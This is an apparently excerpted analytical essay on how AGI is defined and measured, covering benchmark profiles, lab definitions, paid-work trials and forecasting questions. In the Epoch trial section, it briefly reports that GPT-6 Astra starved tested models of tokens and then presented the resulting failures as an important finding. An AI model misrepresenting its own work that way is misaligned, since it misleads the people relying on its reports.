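GPT-4 scored zero in four areas. GPT-5 scored zero in only one, long-term memory storage, but it also got no marks for several abilities within other areas. It could not avoid hallucinations reliably, solve visual puzzles such as mentally folding a shape, judge simple music, or work out a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". In the speed tests, it got full marks for reading, writing and simple sums, and none for the other seven, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

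These scores are for old models. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models that prompted this year's claims of AGI have no official score.

A system scores 100% only if it gets full marks in every area, so at that threshold the average and the minimum give the same verdict. The choice between them matters if the threshold is lower, such as 90%, or if someone reads GPT-5's 57% as more than halfway to AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage and so have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is a better argument for using the minimum than for using the average they chose.

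The equal weights are another weak point. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose them to prioritize breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and the other seven areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three counted for only 5% each, it would score 48.5%. The first set of weights suits a job that is mostly reading and writing reports, and the second suits one that involves learning on the job and dealing with the physical world.

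### Scores that penalise imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and proposes a score that falls when the profile is uneven. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = (average of all the scores, each raised to the power p)^(1/p)

With p at 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24%, down from the 58% he uses as its plain average, and GPT-4 scores 7%, down from 27%.

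The size of that fall depends heavily on how zeros are handled. Because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, its geometric mean is zero and its harmonic mean can't be calculated. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one-millionth, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 1% would give a geometric mean of about 39% and make his overall score about 36%, and nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between the two floors.

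The same choice distorts the measurement of progress. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in memory storage, from 0 to 30%. Its average rises by three points, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. More than half of the gain in the geometric mean would come from raising memory storage from 0 to 1%.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because his measure and ARC-AGI-2 don't share a scale, and solving coloured-grid puzzles doesn't require long-term memory. This year's best contest entry scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't mean anyone has fixed the memory problem.

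He also applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Gemini 3 Pro scores 67%. On one of them, a set of very hard contest mathematics problems, Gemini 3 Pro got 23.4% and the three other models got less than 2%. This lowers their overall scores considerably, even though most well-educated adults would also get close to nothing. A measure of AGI should compare each score with a human one before combining them. *A Definition of AGI* comes closer to this because it tests abilities that educated people commonly have.

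Fourati's main point still holds despite these problems. A system with no lasting memory isn't 90% of the way to doing everything an adult can do. But a formula that multiplies scores needs accurate scores near zero, and those are usually the least accurate. Publishing the profile and its lowest score would give readers the same warning without the multiplication.

### Time horizons in different fields

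Time horizons also show this unevenness, in a single unit across fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from nine existing benchmarks. In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons had been doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were far shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind.

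A constant delay of two years would be a modest obstacle to AGI. Self-driving is more worrying for anyone who expects all abilities to arrive together. METR estimated that the performance of Tesla's system doubled only about every 20 months. Software horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, while driving performance grows by about half. If both rates continued, the gap would widen about fivefold each year, and the profile would become more uneven even as every ability improved.

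METR concludes that when AI automates a whole field of work probably depends on the last skills to be automated. Those skills may be missing from its benchmarks, which barely cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR's estimate for computer use is also rough, because it had only overall scores and estimated task lengths for the OSWorld benchmark and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

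### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

A profile can also be uneven within a single area, when a model answers a question correctly and then gets a nearly identical one wrong. Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to measure this. It contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations.

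To pass a family of four questions, a model has to answer each question correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86% of families on average. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

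Some drop in the score is inevitable when the test requires 16 correct answers. If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would pass only 70% of families (0.978^16). It passed many more than that, so its mistakes must cluster in weak spots in its profile, on a few questions that it gets wrong repeatedly.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all errors and miscounted objects 23%. Visual errors are so common partly because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, but a prompt with an image was also at least twice as likely as a text prompt to produce a wrong answer.

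The exam is evidence that models have weak spots, but not that they are generally worse than people. Kelly and colleagues selected for failures by keeping an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. Faisal reports that the people who checked the original questions were right 90.8% of the time on one attempt, which is below the best models' score for the full exam. A person asked the same kind of question 16 times would also make occasional mistakes, though these would probably be more spread out, whereas a model may fail on the same picture every time.

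### Which gaps close

Some gaps have closed because the models improved. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 text-based trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Its makers have since crossed out their website's claim that people outperformed every model tested. Nine people is a small baseline, but trick questions were once a standard example of what language models could not do.

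Other gaps came partly from the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 once its harness kept its earlier reasoning, so weakness at unfamiliar games only partly explains its lower score without that feature. Search and saved notes can also make up for unreliable recall and missing memory, although *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions".

Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text in Humanity's First Exam, so a larger machine budget would not close the gap in vision. A likely explanation is that when a model misreads an image, any further reasoning starts from the wrong facts. *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can work out spatial arrangements from pictures, fits this explanation. Its largest group of errors came from misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the image, ahead of faulty reasoning. *HumanSightBench*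 (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

Tools might do more for vision than extra thinking. A model with a code interpreter could enlarge part of a picture or mark each object as it counts. Kelly and colleagues left out tools and harnesses so that the results would reflect the model alone, so their exam can't show how much of the gap would remain with tools. An older result suggests that tools would not be enough for computer use. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better software might correct. But METR found similarly short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

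Judgment is the hardest gap to assess. Models did poorly on METR's judgment tasks, and both repeated attempts and further training help less when no program can check the result. If one area still keeps systems below human level after vision improves, judgment is a likely candidate.

### Are people any more even?

People have uneven profiles too. A brilliant mathematician may be unable to recognise faces, and almost nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally. Majumdar argues that human ability is adapted to a narrow range of tasks, and that people are not general in any formal sense. If no person passes in every area, a definition that requires a machine to do so demands more than human-level intelligence. Even *A Definition of AGI* has this problem to some extent, because its 100% score describes someone who has mastered every tested ability, which most university graduates have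 not.

Fourati replies that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that extreme imbalance usually goes with impairment. An adult who can prove new theorems but can't remember yesterday would have a serious medical condition. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a profile unlike that of any healthy person.

The reply shows that current systems are unusually uneven, but it doesn't justify requiring a minimum in every area. Correlations between abilities describe populations and allow for many exceptions. A blind person would get no points for visual processing and lose further points for working memory, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests, though he needed care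 for the rest of his life.

Both cases suggest that a weakness matters most when nothing else can make up for it. A definition based on work could therefore set minimum scores only for abilities that a person needs to do the job even with ordinary aids. Blind accountants work with software that reads the screen aloud, so accountancy would need no minimum score for sight. But an accountant who forgot every client overnight could not manage with a notebook alone, unless it was so complete and so quick to search that a stranger could take over each morning.

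## How AI laboratories define their thresholds

The laboratories that build the leading models mostly define their thresholds in a sentence or a short list of levels, rather than with a formula for combining scores. Each definition leaves different conditions unspecified. These omissions can matter in practice because companies have made promises and agreed to payments that depend on what counts as AGI.

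### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The tasks are therefore those people do for pay, but the charter doesn't specify whether the humans are typical adults or people who do each job for a living. It also doesn't limit the time either side may take, or the system's costs, tools or scaffolding. TheDefinition's phrase "highly autonomous" comes closest to a rule about scaffolding, since a system that engineers must prepare for every new job is hardly autonomous, but the charter doesn't specify how much help is too much.

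OpenAI's definition also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes levels of AGI, suggests that it probably doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. The answer could decide whether a system qualifies as AGI. Suppose physical work makes up 40% of the value of all work. If it counts, a system that can only use a computer would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the remaining work to reach "most" of the total (0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 83%). If it doesn't, just over half of the remaining work is enough.

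OpenAI has also worded the definition in other ways. *The OpenAI Mission*, written in 2019 by two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". An automated system can follow a procedure that people designed, so this wording would more easily include a model inside a hand-built scaffold. Later, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and did not mention work. A system that reasons brilliantly but has no lasting memory might count as smarter than most people and still be unable to do most of their jobs.

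The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing and start helping if another safety-conscious project with suitable values comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can estimate that chance without knowing what counts as success, so the vague threshold makes the promise hard to enforce. In a newer document, *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods when it must work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. That commitment depends on whether the problems remain unsolved, so it needs no AGI threshold.

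### The contract with Microsoft

For several years Microsoft's licence covered only the technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits.

Accountants could check a profit threshold more easily than anyone could check the charter's definition, but profit depends on prices and competitors as well as ability. A narrow system that sold advertisements extremely well could meet the threshold, while a system that could do every office job might not, because rivals sold the same service cheaply.

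In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Under a revision in April 2026, the revenue-share payments continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" that September should therefore not have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

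### OpenAI's levels and research goals

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five levels of progress, called chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Two of the levels include conditions about tools or time, which OpenAI's charter lacks. A reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and an agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. At the fifth level, AI can do the work of a whole organisation.

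The order of the levels implies that systems will master one before the next, which has not quite happened. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof looks like the work of an innovator, yet the company's agents still fail more than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours.

OpenAI's more recent goals concern its own research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of having an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of graphics chips by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first goal is unusual in specifying how much hardware the system would use. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered it the research intern he had wanted.

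"Intern" identifies a comparison group but not a precise standard. Human interns work under supervision, and they know much more at the end of a summer than at the start. A system could match an intern's first week but not the last, and the goal doesn't specify which is required.

The 2028 goal looks much further off. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a better way to train models. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its gains, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. One invention is a small sample, and most human researchers given the same task would not have matched a published success either. The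 result suggests that agents can't yet replace a strong research team, but it is weaker evidence that they do worse than a typical researcher.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues rate a system by how well it performs on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
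| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent writers. This is far more precise than the charter's "humans". In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and no system as Competent AGI, the level they think best fits most older definitions. They place the charter's definition two levels above Competent, at Exceptional. That seems too strict, because a system could outperform the typical practitioner in most jobs without reaching the 99th percentile in any of them.

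The paper is less precise about breadth. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile in four of ten equally common areas, at the 90th in three, at the 50th in two, and below the 50th in one. If "most" means more than half, the system is Expert AGI, because it reaches at least the 90th percentile in seven areas. If "most" means at least 90%, the system is only Competent AGI, and if it means at least 95%, the system falls short of Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, but do not specify it.

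Google DeepMind's paper "Levels of AGI" sets no time limits. It proposes that the task should determine whether the people compared with an AI may use tools, including AI tools. For a self-driving car, it favors a comparison with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver the car would replace. The threshold then rises whenever the aids improve, just as a threshold based on experts who use AI rises when that AI improves. A rising threshold still makes sense for deciding whether to put the car on the road.

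Two principles in Google DeepMind's paper "Levels of AGI" can conflict over how much preparation an evaluation should allow. The first is that a system qualifies once someone has demonstrated that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it. The second is that benchmarks should approximate what users actually get. The paper rates DALL·E 2, an image generator, as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best work. The same model could therefore receive different levels depending on whether an evaluator follows the first principle and hires a skilled prompt writer or follows the second and recruits ordinary users.

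"Levels of AGI" puts autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. A system could therefore count as AGI on Google DeepMind's levels even if people kept it under close control. The definition in OpenAI's charter also requires the system to be highly autonomous.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a cognitive framework that partly specifies which tasks to test. It lists ten abilities, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and proposes comparing a system's score in each with the range of scores from a representative sample of adults. This sample is easier to beat at specialised work than the skilled adults used for comparison in 2023. The framework scores each ability separately, so anyone who wants to judge whether a system is AGI still has to choose how to combine the scores.

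Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and one of Morris's co-authors, helped popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s. He described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He now calls this "minimal AGI", and reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human cognition, including the achievements of the most exceptional scientists and artists. Even minimal AGI comes close to a minimum rule, under which a system's weakest ability decides whether it qualifies. A system could prove theorems beyond any living mathematician and still fall short because it can't reliably count the mugs in a photograph.

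### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use all the tools available to a remote worker, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when needed. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

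Amodei specifies more of the conditions than other laboratories do, but he doesn't say who builds the scaffold. He also describes millions of copies, which makes it unclear whether he means a single system or an organisation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, rather than whether it counts as AGI. The 2025 version included a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. A higher threshold covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Testing under the policy also took into account how much scaffolding, further training and expert prompting might improve a model. This makes sense for safety, where underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. In a claim of AGI, the same allowance would credit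 the model with work done by the people who built the scaffolding, ran the training and wrote the prompts.

The table shows which conditions each scheme specifies.

| Scheme | Tasks | Humans compared | Time | Tools | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Blank | Blank | Blank | Only "highly autonomous" |
| OpenAI's five levels | Broad kinds of work | People with doctorates, at level two | Several days, at level three | None for the human, at level two | Blank |
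| OpenAI's research intern | AI research | Interns | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Most cognitive tasks, with no list | Percentiles of skilled adults | Blank | Depends on the task | Blank |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks people can typically do | Typical people | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Most relevant fields | Nobel Prize winners | Tasks of hours to weeks | Those of a remote worker | Blank |
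| Anthropic's 2025 research threshold | Entry-level AI research | Its own junior researchers | Blank | Blank | Tests allow for improvements |

### Does the charter's definition already apply?

Around the end of 2025 Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra discussed the claim in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 and rejected it. With the unstated steps filled in, a case for Ball's conclusion would run like this:

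1. The charter requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
2. The work it refers to is work that people can do at a computer.
3. A model that can write and run programs can attempt nearly all such work.
4. It does most of that work better than humans do.
5. It needs little supervision, so it is highly autonomous.

Whether the fourth step is plausible depends on who the humans in the first step are. If they are typical adults, who have never drafted a contract or written a program, it is plausible even for Opus 4.5. But employers pay people who already know how to do the work, so "economically valuable work" more naturally suggests a comparison with them.

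Cotra objects mainly to the third and fourth steps. She points out that Opus 4.5 could not do some useful cognitive work that people can, such as running a vending machine at a profit. The charter requires only "most" work, so a single example can't refute the claim, but she thinks the failures share a cause, which is that AI agents lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. In her view, this explains why they do worse on long, open-ended projects even where they beat experts at one-off tasks.

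A defender could reply that the comparison should include the scaffold, since saved notes can then stand in for memory and automatic tests can catch mistakes. Cotra doubts that these systems lack only a better scaffold or prompt. Since she wrote, models in scaffolds have progressed from tasks of about five hours to tasks of about a week on METR's measure. This supports the defender, although those are mostly software tasks with checkable answers. But counting the scaffold makes the fifth step harder to defend, unless one general scaffold works for nearly every job or the system builds its own.

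Cotra herself doesn't think the dispute is worth much effort, and would rather forecast when AI systems could sustain themselves without any people.

Others base the case on the word "general". The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that language models differ from earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold because training them on so much human writing opened up a vast range of uses beyond their original purpose. Morris and colleagues had already answered a similar argument from 2023. They agree that generality is crucial but also require performance, so a model that can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct is not yet general enough. Even if Sloan is right that language models are general, they would not necessarily meet the charter's definition, which requires them to outperform people.

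At the other extreme, a commenter on the forum post *AGI is Here* proposes that an AI is unambiguously narrow if a typical person can do any computer task that the AI can't. This is close to Legg's definition of minimal AGI. It would rule out every current system, but it doesn't refute Ball's argument, because the charter allows for some failures.

### Paid work as a test

The fourth step is the easiest to test. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count it as a success if it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16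 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1% for Fable 5.

A system exactly as good as the professionals would succeed at least half the time, because ties count as successes. Fable 5 was therefore far from outperforming them. The newer agents also had stronger scaffolding, so the improvement is not due to the model alone.

The index isn't a representative sample of paid work. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Many depend on seeing or hearing the result, so weak vision would hurt a model much more here than in bookkeeping. The index is good evidence that models can't yet take over most freelance design and media work, and weaker evidence about office work in general.

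### Epoch AI's trial

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models can do its own employees' jobs. The project grew out of its *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each of three tasks from his work. The agents failed all three. Ho acknowledged that he could have done much more to improve their results, so this was closer to a test of out-of-the-box than scaffolded performance.

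A larger round followed in October 2026, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. These conditions approximate the charter's "highly autonomous" well, while allowing ordinary workplace preparation.

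*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would be willing to automate a task only if a model met all of them.

A model can score 65% and still complete far fewer than two-thirds of the tasks. If it met each of a task's ten criteria with an independent probability of 65%, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. Even at 95% per criterion, its work would be fully acceptable only 60% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but the example shows why someone may still have to check and repair nearly everything a high-scoring model produces.

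The mistakes were often failures of judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. The leading models did better at coding and data analysis, where the assignment was clearer.

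In November Epoch tested six newer models on real tasks from its work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, five points above the best models in October. Despite that score, its work still needed human repairs to be acceptable.

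The result contrasts with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which advertises professional outputs that match industry standards. Both could be true if the industry's usual standard is lower than Epoch's, or if OpenAI has clearer assignments in mind. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers another possible reason, finding that the model solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgment, but it fits the kind of mistake Epoch found in the previous version.

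Epoch's standard is in some ways more demanding than the charter's. Employees' first drafts surely miss some of the criteria too, but employees can revise them. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks as models master them keeps the average score down, although adding one more task with full marks to the 11 would raise the average only from 65% to about 68%. The work of a small research organisation is also a tiny part of the economy.

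Even so, the trial counts against the claim that present systems outperform practitioners at most paid work. Epoch's tasks are done at a computer by people who write, program and analyse data, and language models should be best at this kind of work. Ball's conclusion remains defensible if the systems are compared with typical adults, many of whom could not do Epoch's work either. A fairer test of whether systems outperform practitioners would cover many occupations and have employers score first attempts by people and models without knowing which were which.

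## How forecasters define their thresholds

Laboratories can leave their thresholds vague for years, but a forecast of AGI is of little use if nobody can later decide whether it came true. Forecasters call a question resolvable if its wording allows that decision. Suppose one person gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 80%. A common way to score them is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If AGI arrived, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.49 and the second's is 0.04. If it didn't, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.64. Without an agreed threshold, both could claim the lower penalty after Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era".

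The think tank RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. It also separates three targets called AGI: a technical capability, the use of that capability across the economy, and the transformation of society. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing on definitions, includes some based on capability and others based on economic effects. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, one of the earliest, describes systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed economic growth of 10% as the test. Official statistics could show whether Nadella's test had been met, but perhaps years after a system had met Gubrud's definition.

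### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has run two questions about AGI since 2020. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), has four criteria, all meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart, of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
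- score at least 90% on puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the solver has to say what "it" is;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

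The last two criteria limit how the system may prepare, which most definitions of AGI don't do. The SAT condition no longer works well for a model trained on much of the web. Its training data almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams, so it could outscore nearly every student and still fail the condition.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), uses tasks that at least some people can do. Here the system must:

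- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio, with judges who try to unmask it by asking difficult questions;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions;
- average at least 90% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

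The exam criterion sets a minimum for the average score and another for the score in each subject. A system that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 70% in the other would average 94.6% but fail because of the one low score. The programming criterion rules out generating many answers and submitting the best.

The Turing test is the least satisfactory of the four because it rewards imitation. A machine that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would give itself away, so it has to hide some of its abilities to pass. Passing would still be impressive, since two hours is long enough for a judge to teach the system a new game and return to it later. Short tests are much easier. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when its prompt gave it a persona, but in only 36% without one. Metaculus doesn't specify who may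 write such a prompt.

Both questions require a single unified system. The researcher Andy Matuschak quotes Metaculus's explanation that the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, one for each criterion, but a language model that directed a separate robot controller and described what it saw might still qualify. Neither question specifies whether the system may search the web during the exams.

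In late October 2025 the median forecast for weakly general AI was 17 October 2027. The median for the harder question moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October 2025. By mid-March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. Models improved rapidly over those 13 months, but the forecast date moved later by more than two years. Forecasters may have become more doubtful about robots, or different people may have taken part. All these figures predate GPT-6 Astra.

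In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, 23 traders betting on the same criteria put the expected date in 2036. That figure is a mean, which a small chance of a very late date can pull upwards, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with an earlier median. Another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, raises the worry that a rigid model unable to develop new capabilities for itself could meet every criterion. It gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the system that met them AGI, but only seven people had traded.

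### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2023 forecast competed with Ngo's. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely drops the term AGI because people define it so differently, and forecasts a sequence of narrower milestones instead.

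| Milestone | What the AI must do | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Do all of an AGI project's coding, as productively as its human coders would without AI | 5% of the project's computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Automate all AI research, with judgment as good as if every human researcher matched the best one | 1% for research judgment, plus the 5% for coding |
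| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | Those of a large technology company, with three months to prepare |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | The same as for TED-AI |

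The order reflects how the group expects progress to accelerate. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster. Good research judgment, which the group calls taste, lets it choose better experiments and learn more from them. A single date for AGI would hide the interval between the two thresholds, whose length largely determines how much warning people get.

The definition of superintelligence measures ability in standard deviations. An ASI must exceed the best person at a task by twice that person's lead over the median professional, so if the best person is five standard deviations above the median, an ASI must be 15 above (5 + 2 × 5). In a normal distribution, about one person in 3.5 million is at least five standard deviations above the average. No real population is large enough to contain anyone at 15, so the definition describes an extreme level of ability without providing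 a way to test for it.

These milestones specify the AI's resources more precisely than the laboratories' definitions do. A TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of all jobs at once, rather than every job, with half of the country's computing power for AI. The three months of preparation also limit scaffolding. The wording gives the AI the time and the company's resources, which suggests that the AI does the preparing, but it doesn't rule out help from the company's engineers. None of the milestones limits which software tools the AI may use.

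### Is "virtually all" too vague?

A reader of a later post by the AI Futures Project objected that TED-AI is useless as a forecasting target unless "virtually" is defined. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at almost the speed of light, since each further percentage point is harder than the last. The comparison is apt because reaching 99% of light speed takes about 50% more energy than reaching 98%.

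Setting the threshold at 95% of remote jobs resolves much of this objection, although the later post didn't repeat that figure. It's still unclear how to count jobs and what it means to automate one completely. Suppose there are 100 equally common occupations, and a system can do every task in 90 of them and 98% of the tasks in the other ten. It can do 99.8% of all the tasks but fully automate only 90% of the jobs, so it falls short of the 95% threshold.

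More precision can also cause problems. *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, avoids asking when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs because forecasters would get stuck on the last 1%. People might keep some of those jobs for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with the effects of AI that matter most. A threshold of 95% reduces this problem, and a forecaster can estimate how much the date would change at 90% or 98%.

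The automated coder milestone has a similar problem. In 2026 the group restated it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Another reader pointed out that no company faces this choice, and that there is a wide range between layoffs ruining a company and the company no longer needing its engineers. The group acknowledged the weakness but said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. One commenter suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. An auditor could check that ratio, but it would also change with the price of computation.

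### What the milestones imply about time horizons and scaffolds

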